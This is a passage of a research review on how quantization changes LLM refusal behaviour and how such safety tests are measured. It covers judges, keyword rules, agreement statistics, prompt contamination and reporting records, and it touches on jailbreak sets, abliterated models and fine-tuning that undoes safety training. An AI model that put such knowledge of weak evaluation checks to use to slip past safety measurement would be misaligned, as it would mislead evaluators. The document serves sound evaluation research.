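The success rate under AQLM rises by 57 points from the first column to the second, but the system prompt and the training examples both changed, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Testing each model under both prompts would separate the two effects.

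The last row is more relevant to quantization. With the obedience examples and the obedient prompt, the 16-bit model already carried out 68.2% of the requests. The 4-bit versions were only 7 to 15 percentage points higher, so most of the rise from the untrained model's 0.3% has little to do with quantization.

### Worked examples before the prompt

Some testers put sample questions and answers before the real prompt. Agnihotri and colleagues used five such examples in their free-text tests because they made the replies more coherent. They used none in their multiple-choice tests of Qwen3-4B so that the context would not steer the model.

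That concern also applies to safety tests, where the direction of the effect would depend on whether the sample answers help or refuse. The paper does not describe its examples.

The examples could also hide damage. If rounding makes a model ramble when it receives a question without examples, including five well-formed answers in the prompt may prevent this. The test then measures how the build behaves with help that most users will not give it.

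Worked examples may even contribute to the gap between Qwen3-4B's two baseline rates on SORRY-Bench, 14.7% and 35.9%, which the paper attributes to the change of judge. The experiment with the second judge also used a different selection of requests, and its description does not mention worked examples. Labelling the same saved replies with both judges would show how much of the gap each factor explains.

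### Development prompts and held-out prompts

Researchers often try several models and prompt sets before they decide what to test properly. If they report the data that led to that decision, they will tend to exaggerate the effect, because the most striking result stood out partly by chance.

Kaya used 200 WildJailbreak prompts for this exploration and kept another 400 for the real test. The shifts under the default 4-bit build were:

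| Model | 200 development prompts | 400 held-out prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −14.5 | −10.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | +10.0 | +3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +5.0 | −2.3 |

All three estimates moved towards zero, and one changed sign. Only Llama's shift remained clearly different from zero, and Kaya had predicted its direction before running the held-out prompts.

Held-out prompts come from the same source as the rest of the collection, so they don't protect against its peculiarities. The 5.0-point fall in Llama's compliance on SORRY-Bench is useful because other people wrote those requests.

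*Q-resafe* may have a more direct overlap. It trains its models on 10 AdvBench examples, and up to 100 in some experiments, then measures success on AdvBench. The paper does not mention removing the training examples from the test. Ten of the 520 prompts could change the result by up to 1.9 points, and 100 by up to 19.

### Publishing the prompts

Publishing the exact prompts makes a test easy to repeat, but it can also spread harmful requests and make the test less useful over time. Developers collect training data from the web, so the data can include published test prompts, a problem called contamination. A model trained on a test prompt with a suitable refusal may refuse that prompt but not similar ones.

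Quantized builds inherit any contamination from the original model, so comparing the two does not remove the problem. If memorized refusals survive quantization better than other refusals do, a contaminated test set will understate the loss of safety, and if they survive it less well, the test set will overstate the loss. Neither Kaya nor Agnihotri and colleagues report a check for contamination.

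Researchers differ on how much of their test material to release. Kharinaev and colleagues published their questions and the human labels. *Q-resafe* withholds its obedience examples because of the risk of misuse, so nobody can repeat that part of the study exactly. Kadadekar prefers to release scores and scripts without redistributing the harmful prompts.

Kaya's compromise is to publish each prompt's identifier and labels but withhold the models' replies. Anyone with access to the original set can then select the same prompts and compare results prompt by prompt. This adds no new copies of the prompts to the web, though it cannot undo contamination from copies already there.

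Prompt identifiers work only if they point to the same text for everyone. If one version of a prompt set has 450 prompts and another has 440, prompt 445 is missing from the shorter version, and prompt 300 may be a different request. The record should name the revision of the set and include a hash of each prompt's text, so that another team can check that it has the right wording even if the paper doesn't print the prompts.

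## How far can the labels "safe" and "unsafe" be trusted?

Every rate in a safety test is calculated from labels, so labelling mistakes can change the result even if the build, software and prompts are correct. Testers use a keyword rule, a language model or a human reader to label replies. Each method produces different mistakes, and quantization can make some of them more common.

### Keyword rules

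A keyword rule counts a reply as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I cannot". It takes almost no compute to run and always gives the same text the same label.

A keyword rule can also work well. Agnihotri and colleagues used both a keyword rule and a model judge in one of their tests of Qwen3-4B on SORRY-Bench. Between 16 bits and INT4, compliance rose from 38.3% to 46.2% by the rule and from 35.9% to 44.1% by the judge, an increase of about 8 points in both cases.

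The keyword rule misses refusals that don't use the phrases on its list. Prosvirnin and colleagues tested Qwen3-SafeRL-4B, a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training that rewarded replies for being both safe and helpful and penalized unnecessary refusals. The model answers dangerous requests by pointing out that they are illegal and then suggesting something else. The rule did not recognize this opening, so it found no refusals in 313 replies. It also found none in replies from the abliterated copy of Qwen3-4B, whose safety training had been undone.

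An extra space can make a keyword rule miss a refusal. The tokenizer of Yi-1.5-9B, a chat model from 01.AI, sometimes inserts extra spaces, so "I cannot" becomes "I can not". Xu and colleagues made their keyword rule also compare the text with all spaces removed, but they relied on the WildGuard model for their main results.

The opposite error occurs when a reply starts like a refusal and then complies. Kaya found many such replies from the 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B. A rule that checks only the opening would count them as refusals.

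Quantization can make keyword matching mislabel responses more often by changing how a model words its refusals. In Kadadekar's GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B, the share of refusals with the most common opening fell by about 34 percentage points, so a phrase list that suits the baseline will probably miss more of the build's refusals. Its keyword refusal rate fell at least 17 points further than its judged rate.

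### Model judges

A model judge processes both the request and the reply, so it can detect a refusal with unfamiliar wording or a harmful answer that follows an apology. Some judges, such as Kaya's Qwen2.5-14B, are general chat models given written instructions. Others, such as WildGuard, are smaller models trained only to label text.

Judges also differ in what they classify. WildGuard can label whether a reply is a refusal, while Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta, labels whether it is unsafe. If a reply neither refuses nor helps with anything harmful, WildGuard could therefore count it as compliance while Llama Guard 3 counts it as safe.

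The StrongREJECT grader scored 34.5% of SafeRL-4B's replies as harmful, compared with 4.8% for the original Qwen3-4B. Prosvirnin and colleagues suggest that the grader wrongly scores the model's long, safe alternatives as harmful because it gives low scores only to plain refusals. But their conclusion treats the model as actually disclosing harmful information. They have no human labels to show which explanation is right.

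The grader also often gives high harm scores to sensible answers to harmless prompts, so the team ignored its scores on these prompts and counted only refusals.

Turning a score into a label requires another choice, which is where to set the cutoff. For SafeRL-4B, 8-bit quantization raised the share of replies above the team's cutoff of 0.5 from 34.5% to 37.4% but lowered the average score from 0.385 to 0.373. Quantization therefore appears to make the model slightly less safe when judged by the labels but slightly safer when judged by the average score.

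### Agreement beyond chance

Two judges can agree often without being accurate. If both label 90% of replies as refusals at random, they will still agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Xu and colleagues had WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 label the same 200 replies, treating Llama Guard's "safe" as a refusal and "unsafe" as compliance:

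| | Llama Guard: refusal | Llama Guard: compliance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard: refusal | 128 | 7 | 135 |
| WildGuard: compliance | 7 | 58 | 65 |
| Total | 135 | 65 | 200 |

The judges agreed on 128 + 58 = 186 replies, or 93.0%. Each labelled 67.5% as refusals and 32.5% as compliance, so the chance agreement is

0.675² + 0.325² = 0.561,

and κ = (0.930 − 0.561) / (1 − 0.561) = 0.84.

A higher percentage of agreement can come with a lower κ, because κ corrects for agreement expected by chance. Kaya's model judge and human labels agreed on 81% of replies from Llama-3.2-3B (κ = 0.60) and 90% of replies from Qwen3-4B (κ = 0.52). Qwen3-4B produced few harmful replies, so two judges who usually answered "not harmful" would agree on about 79% of its replies by chance, compared with about 52% for Llama-3.2-3B.

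Kadadekar reports that two judges, Gemma 3 and Claude Sonnet 4, agreed on 89.9% of 11,470 replies, with a κ of 0.873. If every reply had been judged with the same two labels, 89.9% agreement would give a κ of at most about 0.80. The calculation probably pooled several tasks with different labels, such as refusal or compliance for one and biased or unbiased for another. Because no judge would label an answer to a bias question as a refusal, pooling lowers the agreement expected by chance, here to about 20%, and so raises κ.

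The judges' agreement varied by task. They agreed on 91.1% of AdvBench replies, 86.1% of jailbreak replies and 73.8% of answers to the truthfulness questions. According to Kadadekar, they disagreed mainly about harmful content accompanied by a disclaimer, which Claude was less likely to count as a refusal. Agreement between two language models does not show that either is right, because both may misclassify the same kinds of reply.

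### Human labels and replies cut short

Human labels are the usual standard for checking a model judge, but annotators also need a rule for borderline cases. Xu and colleagues told two annotators to count any usable harmful help as compliance, even if it came with a warning. The annotators agreed on 95% of 200 replies (κ = 0.89) and settled the rest by discussion. The model judge, WildGuard, matched their final labels on 94% of the replies.

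Kaya labelled 800 replies from the test with prefilled openings, without knowing which build had produced each one. Kaya was the only annotator, so nobody could measure how often a second annotator would have disagreed. Kaya also saw the two replies to each prompt side by side, which may have influenced the labels.

This table shows the shift in harmful replies at 4 bits, in percentage points, under each set of labels:

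| Source of the labels | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | +19.4 | +0.7 | −4.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | +11.0 | +1.8 | −1.4 |
| Model judge | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |

All three show a clear shift towards harmful replies only in Qwen2.5-3B, but they differ on the size of the shift. Across both versions of that model combined, the judge labelled 21.1% of replies harmful and humans labelled 38.3% harmful.

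Kaya thinks the 128-token limit explains much of the disagreement. Many replies had just begun to comply when they reached it. The judge tended to count a reply as harmful only if the harmful content was already there, while Kaya also counted replies that had clearly begun to provide it. The two disagreed on 27.9% of the replies that reached the limit, compared with 12.9% of those that ended sooner.

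The 128-token limit probably did not create the shift. On 150 of the prompts, the judge measured a shift of 4.0 points with that limit and 6.0 points with a 384-token limit.

The human estimate of 19.4 points is also very imprecise, with a 95% interval from 6.0 to 33.4. Kaya labelled all 101 pairs of replies in which the judge had called only one reply harmful, but only 25 of the 393 pairs in which it had called neither harmful. Each of those 25 pairs therefore represents almost 16 prompts in the estimate.

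The published figures imply that about 14 of the 19.4 points come from those 25 pairs. That sample had just five more pairs in which only the 4-bit reply was harmful than pairs in which only the other reply was. The plan was to label another 100 pairs if κ fell below 0.60. It did for two models, but Kaya did not add the labels.

The pairs on which the judge's labels differed are firmer evidence. Human labellers found only the 4-bit reply harmful in 34 of these pairs, and only the 16-bit reply harmful in 9. These counts support a shift towards harm at 4-bit but do not establish its full size.

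### One model, two fulfilment rates

Agnihotri and colleagues tested the 16-bit Qwen3-4B on SORRY-Bench twice and measured fulfilment rates of 14.7% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge and 35.9% with the benchmark's own judge. The two tests also used different requests and perhaps differed in their use of worked examples. Someone who compared the INT4 build's 19.0% from the first test with the 16-bit model's 35.9% from the second might conclude that quantization had nearly halved harmful compliance, although within the first test the rate was higher for the INT4 build than for the 16-bit model.

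The choice of requests is unlikely to explain the 21-point gap, unless the team chose the first test's 300 requests in a way that favoured certain topics. The benchmark has 450 requests, and the second test used 426 of them. If the model fulfils about 36% of the full set, random samples of 300 will vary with a standard deviation of only about 1.6 points. The main remaining candidates are therefore the judge and the worked examples.

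Quantization had a similar relative effect in both tests, even though their fulfilment rates differed. INT4 raised the odds of fulfilment by about 36% in the first test and 41% in the second, although both estimates are uncertain. The fulfilment rate rose more in the second test, by 8.2 percentage points compared with 4.3, partly because the baseline was closer to 50%.

### Incoherent replies

A judge with only two labels must count nonsense as either refusal or compliance, and either choice can mislead. Xu and colleagues told their human annotators to count garbled replies as refusals, which could make a broken model look safe. The judge for Qwen3-1.7B apparently counted garbled replies as compliance, since many replies that a repetition check classed as incoherent were also labelled as fulfilled.

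Agnihotri and colleagues called a reply incoherent if more than 30% of its three-word sequences were repeats. In one example, a user asked the INT4 build for an insult, and it repeated variations of a sentence about "insinuating". The build also solved only 9.2% of a set of programming problems, compared with 41.5% at 16 bits.

A separate label for incoherent replies would change the safety result. The judge marked 349 of 450 requests as fulfilled by the INT4 build, but 189 of the build's replies were incoherent. Between 160 and 261 replies must therefore have been both coherent and harmful, or 36% to 58% of the total. The same calculation gives 54% to 57% for the 16-bit model. Despite the reported rise of 20.9 points, coherent harmful replies could have fallen substantially, and they can have risen by at most about 4 points.

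The repetition check misses nonsense that isn't repetitive, and it can flag a reply that gives usable harmful instructions before it starts repeating itself. Both labels may therefore be correct for some of the replies marked "incoherent" and "fulfilled".

Nonsensical output may also explain a strange result from Xu and colleagues. With a 4-bit key-value cache, Qwen2.5-7B apparently refused 97.2% of XSTest's harmless questions but only 10.0% of AdvBench's harmful requests. Its perplexity had risen from 6.5 to about 45,000, so it could barely predict ordinary text. Xu and colleagues interpret the pattern as the model losing its ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. WildGuard may instead have labeled nonsense as a refusal when the question was harmless and as a non-refusal when the request was harmful.

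Kaya's scheme labels incoherent replies separately, which avoids mistaking nonsense for harm. But a build that writes a lot of nonsense will still have a low harm rate, so the share of incoherent replies needs to appear next to the harm rate.

### When a judge's errors cancel

A comparison can survive an inaccurate judge if the judge makes the same errors on both versions. Suppose it detects a share *s* of the harmful replies and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others. If the true harm rate is *p*, the judge will report

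*f* + (*s* − *f*) × *p*.

If *s* and *f* are the same for both versions, the wrongly flagged replies cancel, and

measured shift = (*s* − *f*) × true shift.

The measured shift then has the right direction but is too small. In the human check by Xu and colleagues, WildGuard detected 62 of 68 complying replies and wrongly flagged 6 of 132 refusals. These figures give *s* = 0.91 and *f* = 0.05, so a true shift of 10 points would appear as about 8.7.

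Kaya's judge missed far more harmful replies, about half of those that humans labeled harmful for Qwen2.5-3B, and wrongly flagged about 4% of the replies they labeled harmless. With those error rates, a true shift of 19.4 points would appear as about 9, not far from the 6.2 that the judge measured. Most of the gap between 19.4 and 6.2 could therefore come from the judge missing harmful replies at the same rate in both versions.

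A very large error can also cancel out when a quantized build is compared with its baseline. For Kadadekar's Q4_K_M build of Mistral-7B, the keyword and judged refusal rates differed by 65.5 points. Judged refusal changed by at most 2.7 points in any Q4_K_M build, and this one did not meet the definition of a hidden danger. The keyword rule and the judge therefore probably disagreed almost as much about the baseline. If so, both might still estimate the change caused by quantization reasonably well.

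The errors do not cancel if quantization changes how easily the judge detects harm. Suppose the baseline and the quantized build both give harmful replies to 40% of requests. The judge detects 60% of these replies from the baseline but only 50% from the build, because more of the build's replies are cut short. If the judge never flags a harmless reply, the measured rates will be 24% and 20%. The build will appear 4 points safer, although its true rate of harmful replies is the same as the baseline's.

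New refusal wording can cause the same problem for a keyword rule, and incoherent text can cause it for a model judge. Random labelling errors affect the shift less because they tend to cancel over many prompts, but they still inflate churn.

To find out whether errors cancel, a tester needs human labels for enough replies from each version. Xu and colleagues report that human labels changed the share of lost refusals by no more than 0.3 points in four models. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because only 200 replies were labelled across the four models. The 1.0% share they report from human labels for Llama-3.1-8B would take up nearly all of those replies, since it requires about 100 refusals from the baseline and a matching reply from the quantized version for each.

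The figures fit a different calculation, in which the team corrected WildGuard's labels for the sampled replies and kept its labels for the rest. In that case, the two sets of results would be close even if WildGuard mislabeled many replies outside the sample.

### Measurement without a judge

Prosvirnin and colleagues measure danger recognition inside the model before it replies, so this measure needs no judge. For each layer, they take the 100 words it is closest to producing and count how many are on a fixed list of 170 words associated with danger or refusal, such as "illegal" and "cannot". Their score is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request produces a higher count than a randomly chosen harmless one.

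SafeRL-4B scored 0.976, the original Qwen3-4B 0.973, and the abliterated copy 0.593, not far above the chance level of 0.5. The method therefore separated the model with extra safety training from the one with its refusals removed, which the keyword rule could not do.

The method still depends on a word list, so it can miss danger that the model represents with other words or with phrases of several tokens. Because the list includes words such as "cannot" and "apologize", a high score may reflect an upcoming refusal as well as recognition of danger. The score shows a correlation and does not prove that these internal signals cause the model to refuse.

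A model that recognizes danger can still give a harmful reply. Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B scored almost the same on recognizing danger (0.979 and 0.975), but the StrongREJECT grader judged 6.7% of Qwen's replies harmful and only 2.2% of Gemma's. Prosvirnin and colleagues propose the score as a first check before tests of behaviour, and state that passing it does not certify a model as safe. SafeRL-4B's high score cannot be used to determine whether 34.5% of its replies were really harmful, because the score is not based on replies.

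## What do researchers record, and what is missing?

Researchers need the model's replies to check a judge's labels. They can find out why two tests disagree only if they also know which model file, software and prompts each team used. Most authors describe their prompts and judge fairly well, but they rarely give enough detail to identify the quantized file.

The table shows what five papers state in their own text. Authors may record more elsewhere. Agnihotri and colleagues have a public repository with code and results, and Kaya has one with code, labels and a test plan. Khaybullina tested financial forecasts rather than safety, but kept unusually full records.

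| Field | Kadadekar | Kaya | Agnihotri and colleagues | Prosvirnin and colleagues | Khaybullina |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint revision | Not stated | Part of a hash for each 16-bit checkpoint | Not stated | Not stated | Revision of each GGUF repository, not of the source weights |
| Conversion tool and version | Tools, no versions | mlx-lm 0.32.2; llama.cpp, version not given | Optimum-Quanto for INT4, no version | bitsandbytes, no version | Names of the converters, not their tools |
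| Hash of the quantized file | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Tokenizer source | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Official files, with revision |
| Chat template | Not stated | Default, with a constant date | Not stated | Reasoning mode off | Official, with revision |
| Serving stack | Ollama for GGUF, no version | MLX 0.32.4; llama.cpp | Not stated for the safety tests | Not stated | llama-cpp-python 0.3.16 |
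| Hardware | Laptop and rented GPU | Apple M2 Pro, 16 GB | NVIDIA A100 | Not stated | CPU |
| Prompts | Sets and counts | Sets, counts and identifiers | Sets and sample sizes | Two public sets in full; 70 unidentified prompts from a third | Full text |
| Decoding settings | "Fixed", no values | Greedy, 128 tokens | Length limit only | Greedy | No sampling |
| Judge | Names of both judges | Name, precision and labels | Name | Name and cutoff | Not needed |
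| Raw replies | Withheld | On request | Results in the repository | Not mentioned | Scores published |

None of the four safety papers gives a hash of the quantized file. The missing hash matters less for Prosvirnin and colleagues, because bitsandbytes can quantize a checkpoint while loading it, so there may be no separate file to hash. The checkpoint's revision, the library version and the settings would identify the build, but their paper gives only the settings.

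The judge may be hard to identify too. Kaya's main judge ran at 4 bits, so the labels also depend on a quantized build, and the paper gives no hash for that build. Kadadekar names the main judge by its Ollama label, gemma3:12b, which Ollama can later attach to a different file. The second judge's name, claude-sonnet-4-20250514, is more specific because it includes a date.

### Two 8-bit files with the same name

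Khaybullina shows why researchers need to record more than the model and the format. The study measured how likely a model was to forecast a positive market reaction to invented company results. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, scores from a downloaded Q8_0 file differed from saved full-precision scores by an average of 6.2 percentage points across 48 cases, and by up to 52 points.

For six of these cases, Khaybullina converted the original checkpoint to a 16-bit GGUF file. Its scores stayed within 0.7 points of the full-precision scores, so changing the software and file format was probably not the main cause. Khaybullina then made a new Q8_0 file from the 16-bit one. On the same six cases, its scores differed from the downloaded Q8_0 file's by up to 46 points.

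Only 73 of the 291 tensors in the downloaded file were byte-for-byte identical to those in the rebuilt file. The two files may have come from different source weights or different versions of the converter. The six cases were not a random sample and involved forecasts rather than refusals, so a safety test might show a much smaller gap. Still, if a paper reported only "Qwen2.5-1.5B, Q8_0", readers could not tell which of these files had been tested. Khaybullina could trace the problem this far because the earlier work had recorded the revision of the original checkpoint.

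The tokenizer field also matters, because in two of the study's six GGUF files, the built-in tokenizer split some text differently from the developer's official one. Khaybullina sent the models token IDs from the official tokenizer instead, and published hashes of the prompts and token lists.

### Reporting cards and checklists

Kadadekar provides a reporting card for users of the paper's index of refusal wording. The card has six fields that identify the test: model family, base model, quantization format, judge, prompt sets and types of harm. It also lists four measured changes in wording, the index score, its risk band and details of the calibration data. In the paper's example, the GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B scores 0.43, just inside the high-risk band, which starts at 0.40.

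The card helps readers interpret the index because it shows where the thresholds came from and whether a later user recalibrated them. It does not identify a build, since two people could make GPTQ files from the same model with different calibration texts and fill in all six identity fields identically. The card has no field for the revision, file hash, tool version, tokenizer, template, hardware or refusal rate. The "n_baseline_rows" field is also easy to fill in wrongly, because it holds the number of versions that are *not* baselines.

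The checklist of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, covers research more broadly. In the 16-question copy that Kadadekar filled in, the paper is marked "Partial" for disclosing everything needed to reproduce its main results and for open access to data and code. Kadadekar explains that the release omits harmful replies and packaged attack prompts, and that public links will follow after review.

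These answers are candid, but the one on experimental settings is harder to accept. Kadadekar answers "Yes" and refers to the paper's third section for the decoding settings and judge prompts, but that section gives neither the decoding values for the tested models nor the wording of the judge prompts. Authors can use a checklist to remember what to include, but somebody else has to compare their answers with the paper. None of the 16 questions, as printed in the paper, covers the revision or hash of a model file.

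### Plans written before the test

Pre-registration means writing down the tests and decision rules in advance, which leaves a researcher less freedom to choose a favourable analysis later. Kaya pre-registered the main test of prefilled replies first, the tests of held-out jailbreaks and artificial rounding errors three days later, and the comparison with other quantizers a day after that. According to Kaya, each entry came before the data it concerned.

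Readers can compare the paper with the plan to see what changed. Kaya had intended to measure capability with MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, but used the probability of harmless replies instead. Kaya also increased the number of random error patterns from three to six, and reports that the first three alone led to the same conclusion. Readers would not know from the paper alone that several planned analyses are missing, including intervals for the risk ratios and a layer-by-layer study of the refusal direction.

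The dates in Kaya's plan are weaker evidence than they could be. Kaya kept the plan in a private repository and offers its history on request, but no outsider could see the entries at the time, and whoever makes an entry can set its date by hand. A public registry would have supplied an independent date. If secrecy mattered, Kaya could have posted only a hash of each entry and released the text later.

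Khaybullina also finalised the main prompts before the expanded experiment, but had already seen pilot results and states that this was not a public pre-registration. After three of the model runs, an audit showed that two of the side tests covered only loss-making companies. Khaybullina added 192 prompts about profitable ones, labelled that part exploratory and left the main test unchanged. The records also describe a bug that produced empty scores. Khaybullina discarded these scores and reran the affected cases. A dated account of such problems, which a plan cannot prevent, lets readers judge whether the corrections favoured a particular result.

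### What evaluation software saves

Some testing programs save much of this record automatically. One is lm-evaluation-harness, which Agnihotri and colleagues used for their multiple-choice tests. When it loads a model directly from Hugging Face, its results file can include the repository revision, chat template, random seeds, library versions and a description of the machine. It also saves every prompt and reply if that option is turned on.

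Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute, saves a log of each run that includes the model name, generation settings, prompt identifiers, full exchanges and scores. If the test code is in a Git repository, the log also records the code's version.

These logs are better evidence than an author's memory, but they contain only information available to the program. If a tester loads a quantized model from a local folder, lm-evaluation-harness has no Hugging Face revision to save. If either program sends requests to an Ollama server, it can record the name of the model it requested, but not the hash of the file Ollama loaded or the template Ollama applied. A log also cannot show how many other runs the tester deleted.

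An otherwise detailed record can fail to identify the exact software used. Banterhearts' comparison of Ollama, vLLM and TGI gives a run number, a seed of 42, a limit of 256 new tokens and the exact options for starting vLLM, but it labels the vLLM and TGI packages only as "latest". The test script could have saved each package's hash when it started the software.

### Why researchers withhold replies

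Kaya and Kadadekar withhold the models' replies because some contain harmful instructions. This arguably protects very little, because the models and many of the prompts are already public, so a determined person can generate similar text, and because a 3-billion-parameter model is not an especially good source of dangerous knowledge.

However, a public file with thousands of compliant answers to harmful requests could be used to remove a model's refusals. In *Q-resafe*, ten harmful requests with answers were enough to undo much of a 16-bit model's safety training. This risk seems a better reason for caution than the danger of any single reply.

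Without the text of the models' responses, readers cannot check the labels or apply a better judge later. They cannot find out whether Qwen3-SafeRL-4B gave dangerous help or safe alternatives, or why a keyword rule and a judge gave such different results for a build of Mistral-7B. They also cannot see stray chat markers or repeated phrases, which can reveal a template fault or a broken build.

Kaya's public analysis code reads the original result files, which contain the replies. Another team would have to request those files to run the code unchanged, but could recalculate the main shifts from the public labels.

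### The search for public refusals

Kadadekar looked for public data to test the refusal-wording index outside the original study. The index needs the full text of refusals from several compressed versions of one model, all given the same prompts. Kadadekar checked releases from four projects, and none met these conditions. *Compressed Trust*, a 2024 study of compressed models, had not yet released the models' replies, and HarmBench and BeaverTails had released only summary scores.

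The closest was JailbreakBench, a public collection of jailbreak attacks and replies, but it compares two different models, Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-13B. Kadadekar ran the index on them anyway. Llama-2 refused 79 of 100 prompts, always with the same opening words. Vicuna refused none and began every reply in the voice of a character from the jailbreak prompt.

The index came out as 0.0, or "low" risk, because there were no Vicuna refusals to measure, even though refusals had fallen from 79 to zero. Kadadekar recognised that the data were insufficient and did not treat the score as a finding. Software that reports such scores automatically must not present missing values as low risk.

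This search covered only four projects, and later releases may fill the gap. Agnihotri and colleagues tested several compressed versions of one model on the same requests, so their public results would be suitable if they include the full replies. The model replies from Kadadekar's study would also be suitable, but the planned release leaves out the harmful ones.

The index uses only refusals, most of which are harmless, so Kadadekar could publish those and withhold the other replies. Someone would first have to remove any harmful replies that the judge had mistaken for refusals. Other researchers could then study how quantization changes the wording of refusals, but they still could not find refusals that the judge had missed.

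### Partial substitutes for the text

Controlled access preserves the most information. Kaya offers the replies to researchers on request, which would allow a full relabelling, but access depends on one person answering messages and deciding who counts as a researcher. An archive with written access conditions and a second custodian would be more durable.

Prompt identifiers with labels are easier to share. Another team can use Kaya's release to recalculate both the churn and the shift, but it cannot tell whether a label was right.

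In the data section, Kadadekar lists the outputs of the safety tests and of both judges as part of the planned release, but in the ethics section he promises only aggregated statistics. If only aggregate rates are released, other researchers will not be able to calculate churn.

Researchers can also publish a hash of each withheld reply. If they later share the text, the recipient can confirm that it is the text the judge labelled. Another team that reruns the test can count how many replies match exactly without seeing the originals. But one extra space produces a completely different hash, so a mismatch doesn't show whether the wording changed trivially or the reply changed between refusal and compliance.

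### A minimum record

A useful record has to identify the build, its input and the labels the result is based on. The next table fills in such a record for Kadadekar's published test of an AWQ build of Llama-3.2-3B, using details from the paper and from Banterhearts' reports on the same builds. The last column shows whether another team could complete each field without Kadadekar's help.

| Field | What is public | Can others complete it? |
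|---|---|---|
| Source checkpoint and revision | Model name, but no revision in the paper | Partly; the build's apparent date narrows the choice |
| Quantization tool and settings | AutoAWQ 0.2.9, groups of 128, 128 samples from WikiText-2 | Mostly |
| Hash of the build | None | **No** |
| Tokenizer files and final input tokens | Not in the paper | **No** |
| Serving stack | Probably Transformers | Partly |
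| Hardware | Laptop with a 12 GB RTX 4080 | Yes |
| Baseline and its serving stack | 16-bit, probably in Ollama | Partly |
| Exact prompts | Apparently 100 from AdvBench and 120 jailbreaks | Partly; the paper does not list them |
| Decoding settings | "Fixed" | Only by assuming they match the project's other tests |
| Labelling method | Probably a keyword rule; Gemma 3 and Claude as judges | Partly |
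| Label for each prompt | Perhaps in the planned release | Not yet |
| Replies, or controlled access to them | Harmful replies withheld | **No** |

Readers can work out some missing details. For example, the fall of 22.73 percentage points in the refusal rate means 50 fewer refusals out of 220 replies, but readers can't tell how many replies changed from refusal to non-refusal and how many changed the other way.

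Some of the information in the fields marked "No" may still be recoverable. If Kadadekar kept the build, hashing it would take seconds, and the tokenizer files are probably in the same folder. Otherwise, another team can make a new AWQ build with the same settings but cannot show that it matches the original. The missing input tokens matter most, because a difference in software or template may explain part of the measured drop in refusals.

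### How much work does this add?

Much of the evidence on quantized models comes from people working alone or in small teams. A long reporting form could lead them to test fewer builds or keep their results private, while large companies would have staff to fill it in. This is a serious objection, particularly to requiring human labels or a managed archive.

Limited resources are a less persuasive reason for omitting the basic technical fields. Kaya worked alone on a computer with 16 GB of memory and logged about 108 hours of runs in 207 steps. Khaybullina, also a sole author, produced the fullest record of the five. These two cases show that recording the basic fields does not require a large laboratory, although they do not prove that everyone can do it.

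A test script can automatically record the file hash, software versions, hardware, template, input tokens, decoding settings and time of each run. Storage is rarely an obstacle. Kadadekar's safety tests produced 48,603 replies, which would take up roughly 50 MB at about 1,000 characters each.

Quantization software can record some details of how a model file was made. For example, if the maker uses an importance matrix, llama.cpp can store the names of the matrix file and its calibration text in the GGUF file. If the maker doesn't save these details, later testers cannot reconstruct them from the weights. Researchers still have to explain how they chose the prompts, which runs they excluded and how they labelled borderline replies.

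### Standards and legal duties

There appears to be no widely used reporting standard specifically for safety tests of quantized models. General checklists apply, but an author can complete one without identifying the build, as Kadadekar's answers show.

The European Union's AI Act has required documentation from providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. This requirement is poorly suited to independent quantizers because, under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, someone who modifies another company's model generally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

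Quantization normally uses a tiny fraction of that. Kadadekar made 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds in about 12 hours of GPU time. Under these rules, a person who uploads such a build would therefore usually not have to retest it or record how they made it.
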